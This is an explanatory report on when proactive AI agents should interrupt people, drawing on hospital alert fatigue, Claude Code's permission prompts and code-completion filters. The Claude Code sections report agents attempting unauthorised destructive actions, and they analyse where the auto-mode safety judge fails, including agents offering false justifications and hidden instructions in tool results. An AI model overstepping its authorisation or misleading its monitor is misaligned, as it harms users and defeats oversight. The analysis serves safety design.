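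Some systems use sensors or trained models rather than simple rules. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) uses skin conductance to detect mental overload before it shows in a person's behaviour. The person has to wear a sensor, and overload could mean either that they need help or that they have no attention left for it. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on records of the files, applications and web pages people used. The model takes about 11 milliseconds per event, so it can run continuously. But its training labels indicate whether an event called for assistance, not whether the person had time for it.

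A calendar can show that the user is giving a presentation, but an empty hour may be one they kept free to concentrate. When the user is away from the computer, the agent has even less information, since a phone in a pocket reveals little about what its owner is doing.

The agent could ask users when they want help, but each question is another interruption. Settings avoid this, and participants in both the student experiment and the ProAIDE study wanted control over when help arrived. They disagreed on the right setting. One ProAIDE user wanted an automatic review after every commit, while another found dismissing the offers annoying.

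### Holding proposals for a break

If the agent has a proposal ready at a bad moment, it can keep it until the next break or combine it with others. In the earlier example, the filter shows 6.6 proposals a day, and each interruption takes 1.5 minutes. Suppose 1 minute of that is switching and half a minute is reading. The proposals then take 9.9 minutes a day if shown separately, 5.3 in two batches, and 4.3 in one, because the user switches only once per batch.

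The daily batch saves 5.6 minutes, but some proposals lose value while they wait. The good ones are worth 30 minutes a day if the user sees them at once, so the batch is worthwhile only if the delay reduces that value by less than about 19%. A suggestion to tidy a folder can wait until evening. A warning about Thursday's flight can wait until a presentation ends, but by evening the client's other free times may be taken. In programming, a bug warning becomes less useful as the developer writes more code that depends on the mistake. Students in the experiment by Chen and colleagues valued suggestions that let them fix errors early.

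None of these experiments tested a daily batch, and the evidence on delay comes mostly from shorter waits. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a two-month study in which a system used feedback to delay its code suggestions. The acceptance rate rose from 4.9% to 18.6%, and wasted calls to the model fell by 75%. If a wasted call is one that produced a suggestion nobody accepted, users accepted about 54 suggestions for every 49 they had accepted before. The acceptance rate would then have risen mostly because the system made fewer unwanted suggestions.

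Interruptions can also pile up at breaks. In the Gallup interview, Mark said that people who sat near their colleagues could hear when someone reached a natural stopping point, and waited until then to interrupt. Their colleagues got longer stretches of uninterrupted work, but then faced "bang, bang, bang, one interruption after another". Similarly, an agent that holds its proposals until the next commit may deliver them at the same time as email notifications, calendar alerts and other agents' proposals, if those are also held until then.

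## Medication alerts in hospitals: why frequent warnings get ignored

Most experiments on interruption last minutes or days, too short to show how people treat unrequested advice after years of it. Medicine has a much longer record of such advice. Prescribing software checks each new order against a database of rules and shows a *drug-interaction alert* when a doctor selects a drug that could react badly with another the patient is taking. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the alert describes the interaction and its possible effects, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. The doctor can change the order or *override* the alert, which means closing it and prescribing the drug anyway.

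Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reviewed 16 studies and estimated a rate of 90%. It found that the rate was high even after adjustments that greatly reduced the number of alerts.

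The seriousness of a warning seems to make little difference to whether prescribers override it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports even higher override rates for allergy alerts, 98.5% when the recorded reaction was life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not.

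### When an override is correct

Doctors may have good reason to override an alert, so a high override rate does not prove that they are tired of alerts. Some overrides follow the alert's advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). Some of them probably did, while others may have picked the reason that let them close the alert fastest.

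Many alerts are also irrelevant to the patient. At the teaching hospital, one pairing of two types of blood thinner set off half of the very severe alerts. The software checked too long a period, so it could treat drugs given at different times as overlapping. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides there recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

Other reviewers have found more mistaken overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the inappropriate share ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so there is no reliable general figure.

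A better test of fatigue is whether doctors still respond to the alerts that matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* compared alerts with patients' medical records and found that only 7.3% of the alerts were appropriate. Doctors responded wrongly to 6% of all alerts, but a doctor who ignored every alert would have been wrong only about 7% of the time. Nearly two thirds of the wrong responses were to appropriate alerts, so doctors mishandled roughly half of the alerts that mattered and about 2% of the others. The paper attributes this to a habit of overriding, formed by the many inappropriate alerts, though it also says that some alerts were too vague to help.

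### Overload or desensitisation

Researchers have two main explanations for alert fatigue. The *overload* explanation is that clinicians have too many alerts and too much other work to pick out the relevant alerts. The *desensitisation* explanation is that people respond less to an alert the more often they see it, because they get used to it or learn that it is seldom relevant.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested these explanations on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts,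 so that rate had little room to fall, and the reminders provide the clearer evidence.

If overload was the cause, acceptance should have been lower among clinicians who had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The researchers could not judge over a million alerts by hand, so they estimated how many were uninformative by counting repeats, which were alerts the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats.

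Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders at about the same rate as the others. But each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% lower chance of acceptance, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats with a 10% lower chance. These are relative changes, so a 20% acceptance rate would correspond to 14% with one more reminder per appointment.

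To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders, expecting acceptance to peak early and then decline. Only a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65 followed this pattern, and its acceptance probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

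Six reminders are too few to be strong evidence against desensitisation. The clinicians typically received over 4,000 reminders a year, and may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard, in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

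The evidence for overload also has a weakness, because the acceptance rate can fall even when clinicians stay just as attentive. If every appointment produces exactly one reminder worth accepting, and the clinician accepts only that one, the acceptance rate is 33% with three reminders and 25% with four. At the study's median of 3.2 reminders per appointment, this dilution alone would reduce the acceptance rate by 24% for one extra reminder. That is within the study's margin of error of 18% to 40%, so the extra reminders may just have been less relevant.

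The finding about repeats fits both explanations. Ancker and colleagues count repeats as overload because each one takes effort to review and dismiss, but clinicians could also learn from repeats to expect irrelevant alerts. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats when they had overridden it the first time, and 52% when they had accepted it.

Some dismissals may instead come from bad timing. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, described opening records "with a very specific goal" and not wanting to deal with something else at that moment.

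The right remedy for fatigue with a proactive agent depends on its cause. The example filter for the office worker shows 6.6 proposals a day, of which 3 are good. If the user is overloaded, showing half as many could help, even if the agent chose them at random, because the user would have time to consider each one. If the user has learned that most proposals are irrelevant, the agent would need a better judge, because a random cut would leave precision at 45%.

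Both explanations are reasons not to repeat a proposal the user has dismissed unless something relevant has changed. The Lumière prototype had a similar rule in the 1990s, but more than a decade later each of the New York clinicians was still getting about a thousand repeated reminders a year.

### Filtering out alerts

The simplest way to reduce alerts is to show only those about serious risks. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) describes a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, where doctors saw alerts only for drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations, monitoring improved and patients spent less time in intensive care. However, four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come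 from introducing alerts rather than removing them.

Machine learning can make finer distinctions. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies and found that machine learning reduced the number of alerts by 14% to 90%. Hospitals had adopted only two of the ten systems, and none of the researchers had tested their system on data from another hospital.

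One of these studies, *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts*, used about 3.5 million alerts from University of Utah Health. The researchers trained models to predict which alerts a user would ignore, requiring the filter to keep at least 99% of the alerts that users acted on. The best model could have removed 54% of all alerts. Users would have acted on 19% of those that remained, compared with roughly 9% of the original alerts. Even so, such a filter could hide about 3,000 alerts a year that users would have acted on.

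The condition also protects only the alerts that users noticed. If doctors habitually ignore a type of warning that matters, a model trained on their responses will learn to hide it. Nothing will then correct the model, because users can't respond to a hidden alert, just as they can't respond to a proposal that an agent holds back.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a model that finds patterns in how users respond to alerts and turns them into readable suggestions, for example that users are less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a patient in hospice care. Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made themselves, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. These 96 suggestions would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. The reduction is much smaller than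 in Utah, but staff can examine each rule before it hides any alerts. However, they would have to sort through about 18 suggestions for each one that met the researchers' standard.

Another approach is to look for different problems. MedAware, a commercial system, looks for prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. Graafsma and colleagues report a trial by Segal and colleagues in an Israeli hospital, where MedAware ran alongside the existing rule-based system. Converting the results to a common scale shows what each system contributed:

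| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Rule-based system | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 371 | 4 |
| Clinically relevant alerts | 59 | 3.4 |
| Alerts that changed what doctors did | 20 | 1.7 |

MedAware's alerts were clinically relevant 85% of the time, compared with 16% for the older system. But the older system led to over ten times as many changes in treatment because it gave so many more alerts. Most of MedAware's alerts came from monitoring patients after the prescription, which the older system did not do, so the two systems partly caught different errors. The figures do not measure how much harm either system prevented.

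The other system in use, at a Korean children's outpatient service, reduced alerts from 1,613 a month to 158. In testing, it detected 81% of prescription errors, and 73% of its warnings were correct.

Even when doctors follow alerts, patients may be no better off. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies of 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts had a modest effect on prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm* (Young, Baysari and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,144 patients taking opioids at five Australian hospitals. The alerts reduced the odds that a patient had any potential interaction by 45%, but did not change the odds of an interaction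 that mattered clinically. Those alerts would look successful if judged by how often doctors changed a prescription. An agent's acceptance rate can likewise overstate how much its proposals help the user.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Hospitals have reason to tolerate far more false alarms than users of a personal agent do, because ignoring a medication alert can kill a patient, while missing an agent's suggestion usually loses the user a few minutes. Baysari, Li and colleagues found in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* that 200 of 37,229 potential interactions harmed a patient, or about one in 186. If every potential interaction set off an alert that took half a minute to read, doctors would spend about an hour and a half reading alerts for each harmful interaction. That would be worthwhile if it reliably prevented a serious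 injury, but alerts made no significant difference to harm in that study.

At the same proportion, an office worker would spend more than four and a half hours reading 186 proposals, at 1.5 minutes each, to find one that saves 10 minutes. The designer of a personal agent therefore doesn't need to keep 99% of the good suggestions. Some warnings, such as those about fraud or a missed medical appointment, are exceptions and deserve a lower threshold.

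Hospitals also have institutional reasons to keep alerts. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Melissa Baysari, who led the five-hospital study, says her team struggled to find hospitals willing to leave interaction alerts off, because everyone assumed the alerts worked. She argues that adding more alerts shifts responsibility from the organisation to the clinician, who is blamed for missing an important one.

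The developer of a personal agent could shift responsibility in the same way by asking the user to approve everything. Permission requests resemble medication alerts more closely than suggestions do, because a user who approves a request without reading it lets the agent go ahead with the action, just as a doctor who overrides an alert without reading it may let a patient get a dangerous combination of drugs. Coding agents such as Claude Code ask for such approval many times in a working session.

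## Claude Code's permission prompts: approval fatigue measured

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. It edits a project's files and runs shell commands, which can run tests but can also delete folders or send private files to a server. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the developer approves or rejects each one, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Manual mode was the default until August 2026.

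Developers approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented.

The approval rate alone, like the override rate for medication alerts, is a poor measure of attention because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a developer who judges every request perfectly will approve 99%, and one who never reads them will approve 100%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that developers became less attentive or that newer models made fewer bad requests.

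The 39% shows that the same users do push back on some things, but plans differ from commands. To reject a plan, the user picks "keep planning" and tells Claude Code what to change, so many rejections may be requests for a revision. Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, found that plans and previews of file changes carry the most information, while prompts for single commands, often one line of raw code, carry the least.

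### How developers avoid the prompts

People's efforts to get rid of the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

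Smaller studies of other agents found similar habits. In a user study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine whatever the script contains.

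Being careful in general doesn't seem to prevent this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). But developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to do so for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. The survey can't show cause, but it suggests that people check more when they have something concrete to look at.

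### One dangerous command per session

Measuring attention directly requires showing people a request they should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

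The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow from these figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
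| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the total blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rejection rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but they let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have recognised the danger.

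The decline was also measured across different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized when the command appeared. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so those who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because a mistake could not harm their own projects, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", which suits a checker with a written list of dangerous actions. Since no safe commands were planted, a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

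These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain, but they probably don't explain all of it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

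### A cheap check, then a careful one

In auto mode, a second model judges most shell commands and network requests in place of the developer. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without this check, since the developer can review and undo the edits later.

The judge first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action goes ahead. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same material again and reasons through it before making the final decision. In March, Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, and on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised:

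| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first pass would flag 850 and the second would release 810 of them. Only about one harmless action in twelve therefore needs the slow, compute-intensive reasoning. The first pass has to be overcautious because the second checks only flagged actions and cannot catch a harmful one that the first allowed.

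The second pass also releases some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, or about 9 of the 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee rejected or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which the request did not cover. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully. The August experiment compared auto mode with people who mostly did not review actions that carefully.

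When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the judge blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so a session that reaches the limit probably has a persistent problem. The agent may keep attempting something it shouldn't, or the judge may lack information about the user's systems.

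The agent handles most blocks itself, so the judge can block many harmless actions without often interrupting the user. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the judge will block about 8 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, which means five out of six blocks will be mistakes. If each block produced a prompt, the user would soon learn to approve them all. Instead, a mistaken block usually just makes the agent try again.

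### When the judge doesn't know what the user meant

The error rates can be much higher when instructions are vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and two other agents on 128 tasks from a set that deliberately leaves some limits unstated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

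Claude Code's judge allowed 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (54%) and blocked 19 of the 52 that stayed within it (37%). It was not significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one, and it usually had no way to tell them apart. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

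The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch. On the same actions, Claude Code's judge allowed 8% of forbidden actions, down from 67%, and blocked 2% of permitted ones, down from 42%. The starting figures differ from the first test because the judge's decisions vary from run to run. Using a stronger model brought no real improvement. It allowed fewer forbidden actions in Claude Code only because it refused to complete the second check, which the software treats as a block.

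Clear limits helped the proposer even more than they helped the judge. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action.

Users can also state limits during a conversation. If a user says "don't push", the judge stops the agent from uploading its changes until the user lifts the restriction. But the judge finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so it can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for anything that matters. A personal assistant has the same problem if a user's request to stop suggesting something exists only in an old chat.

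### Keeping the agent's argument from the judge

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent can produce a persuasive but false justification, for example "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and the judge may accept it instead of checking what the user said. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of web pages, because they could contain hidden instructions.

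Anthropic also tested giving the judge more or less information. When the judge also received the agent's messages and the results, it performed worse on the dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. It doesn't say how much worse the judge performed, and it describes adding the messages and results together, so the effect of the messages alone is unknown. A judge that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

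Removing the results also deprives the judge of useful facts. If the agent cancels a job by its ID, the judge may not know whose job it is. Yang and colleagues found that, when the permitted scope was stated, judges missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations without the results and 4% with them.

One solution is to give the judge facts that do not pass through the agent. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work itself before a command that could destroy it, and passes the result to the judge. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a system called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated workspace, reports the changes to the judge, and undoes them if the judge blocks the command. The judge needs this report because the same command to clear out old files can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, and the judge cannot tell which from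 the command's text alone.

### From permission requests to suggestions

A judge of unsolicited suggestions could work from similar material. For the delayed flight, it could receive the airline's email, the calendar entry and the draft note to the client, but not the agent's account of why the matter is urgent. The agent's wording is harder to leave out for suggestions than for commands, because the user will read it and may find it vague or misleading. A second check could review the wording once the judge has decided the idea is worth raising. Withholding the agent's account does not reduce self-preference if the judge and the proposer are the same model.

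A filter for suggestions could also save computing time by using two passes, but its first pass should keep anything promising, because an idea rejected there is lost. Auto mode's first pass instead flags anything doubtful, since any action it allows goes ahead. If the filter's first pass kept 95% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad, the second pass would examine about 15 of the office assistant's 40 daily ideas (3.8 good and 10.8 bad).

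Auto mode's fallback to the user does not suit a proactive agent, because a run of 20 weak ideas is no reason to show the user the twenty-first. Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions, which users can open to approve a retry, is a better model. A similar list of held-back suggestions would let curious users find some of the good ones the filter wrongly rejected, without interrupting them.

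Judging suggestions is also harder than judging permissions. A permission judge can compare each action with what the user asked for and with a written list of dangerous actions. A judge of suggestions has no request to compare them with, and nobody can list in advance everything a person would find useful. Most of auto mode's mistakes were about what the user wanted, which is most of what a judge of suggestions has to decide.

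Approval fatigue probably also affects people reviewing a personal agent's proposals, though the experiment covered single sessions of programming. An assistant that shows 6.6 proposals a day will reach 50 on the eighth day, and the results do not show whether people's attention recovers overnight. If the assistant also sends permission requests, having an automatic judge handle the routine ones would leave users more attention for its proposals. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated this kind of reduction and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. That result depends on an assumed rate of fatigue.

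Fatigue also makes the record of a user's decisions less reliable for an assistant to learn from. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. The Claude Code figures suggest that an approval can reveal little about whether a command is safe. Suppose the same people approve 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, and that 1% of commands are dangerous. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.9%. A rejection raises it to about 4.4%, so a system that learns from these responses should give far more weight to the rare rejections.

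## Code completion: a filter trained on accepted and rejected suggestions

Claude Code's users reject so few permission requests that a judge can learn little from their answers. Code completion produces far more rejections. As a programmer types, the editor suggests a continuation in grey text, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it, presses Escape to dismiss it, or keeps typing. Each suggestion is an unsolicited proposal, and the editor records the programmer's response within seconds, many times an hour.

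Some developers of code completion tools use records of accepted and rejected suggestions to train a separate filter that predicts whether the programmer will accept a new suggestion. Others use these records to train the model that writes the suggestions to offer nothing when acceptance is unlikely.

### Filtering before and after the suggestion exists

The programming assistant GitHub Copilot had a small filter by 2022. Parth Thakkar discovered it by examining the code of Copilot's editor extension, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025). The filter used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Its 11 features included the programming language, the user's response to the previous suggestion and the last characters before the cursor. Text ending in an opening bracket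 scored higher than text ending in a closing bracket, which is more likely to be finished.

Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. It calculated the score before requesting a suggestion, so the score reflected the timing and not the suggestion itself. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal, Fourney and Horvitz, 2024) describes a more elaborate filter, developed using Copilot data from 535 programmers. Like LookOut, which Horvitz also designed, the filter compares the expected benefit of a suggestion with the time it takes from the user. One model uses only the context to estimate how likely the programmer is to reject a suggestion. If rejection is likely enough, the system doesn't generate the suggestion, which saves computing power and waiting time. Otherwise the system generates it, and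 a second model uses the suggestion's text to decide whether to show it.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system could avoid generating 13% of suggestions and hide 25% of those generated, and that users would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones. Suppose programmers see 1,000 suggestions and accept 27.5% of them, which was Copilot's rate in 2022. Hiding 250 would remove about 237 that they would have rejected and 13 that they would have accepted. This would raise the acceptance rate to 35% but remove about 4.5% of the suggestions programmers would have accepted.

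Mozannar and colleagues tested the filter on past records, so they could not see how people respond to an assistant that makes fewer suggestions. De Moor and colleagues tested a similar filter on users of JetBrains editors, where only 31% of generated completions were shown and users accepted only 31% of those. They randomly chose which users got the filter. It raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% among people writing Java, Python and Kotlin. The share of their code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, so they may have received less help overall, but these groups had only 62 to 151 users each and the fall was not statistically significant.

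A second classifier, which decided whether to generate a completion at all, blocked about 20% of requests in a larger test. But the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues attribute the difference to users working differently and creating more opportunities for completions.

### A filter trained on nine people

A simple filter needs much less training data than a language model. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter trained on 2,318 suggestions, mostly from nine regular users at a research centre. It used signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, without reading the code or the suggestion. It blocked a request for a suggestion if the estimated chance of acceptance was 10% or less.

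The filter blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. But the filter probably did not cause all of that rise. On held-out data, it blocked 41.6% of suggestions that users had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. At those rates, it would have raised the acceptance rate to only about 27%.

Accepted suggestions also rose from 18.4% to 22.2% of all requests, including blocked ones. A filter that only removes suggestions cannot raise this rate by itself, so something else must have changed. The researchers compared an earlier period with a later one, and users may have become more familiar with the tool or been doing different work. They may also have paid more attention to suggestions once fewer of them were bad, which would be a benefit of filtering. The study cannot separate these explanations.

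### Teaching the proposer to stay silent

Cursor, which makes a code editor, took the other approach with Tab, its model for predicting a programmer's next edit. Jackson and colleagues wanted to use the model's own understanding of the code to avoid bad suggestions, instead of adding a filter afterwards. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make higher-reward actions more likely.

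In their simplified example, the model receives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion is therefore better than silence when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15.

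This is LookOut's threshold in another form. With a benefit B of 0.75 and a harm C of 0.25, C / (B + C) is 0.25. These rewards imply that an accepted suggestion does three times as much good as a rejected one does harm. For a 40% threshold, the rewards would be 0.6 and −0.4.

The threshold is the minimum chance of acceptance for each suggestion, so the average acceptance rate should be higher. For example, three suggestions with chances of 30%, 50% and 70% have an average of 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

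Training changes the model's behaviour directly, so the model does not have to output a probability. It can use everything it has learned about code, but its threshold is harder to adjust. A designer can change a separate filter's threshold with one setting, but may have to retrain this model.

The method also needs fresh data because each update changes the model's suggestions, making responses to the previous version less useful for training. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, taking one and a half to two hours to deploy each one and collect responses. It could do this because Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

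### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Jackson and colleagues report that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. For example, if users accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, then for every 1,000 it showed, the new model would show 790. Acceptances would go from 300 to 303, and rejections from 700 to 487.

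GitHub has trained Copilot in a similar direction. In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025), GitHub compares each new release with the version already in use. The last column below follows from the other two, if the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accepted:

| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
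|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The acceptance rate rose with every release, but the number of accepted suggestions rose substantially only after the April release. The other releases mainly removed unwanted suggestions, which is useful if those suggestions were distracting. These figures don't isolate the effect of withholding suggestions, because the new models may also have written better suggestions.

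A model can learn to make too few suggestions. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited code, which captured abandoned edits and moments when the right choice was to do nothing.

Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the newest Copilot model, a single model that makes all of Copilot's inline suggestions and can return an empty answer instead of a suggestion. In the first stage of training, 45% of the 17,454 examples had an empty answer. In the second stage, another language model graded the model's answers, and the grades determined its rewards. Microsoft revised the grader's instructions over 24 rounds so that its grades would better match records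 of which suggestions users had accepted and dismissed.

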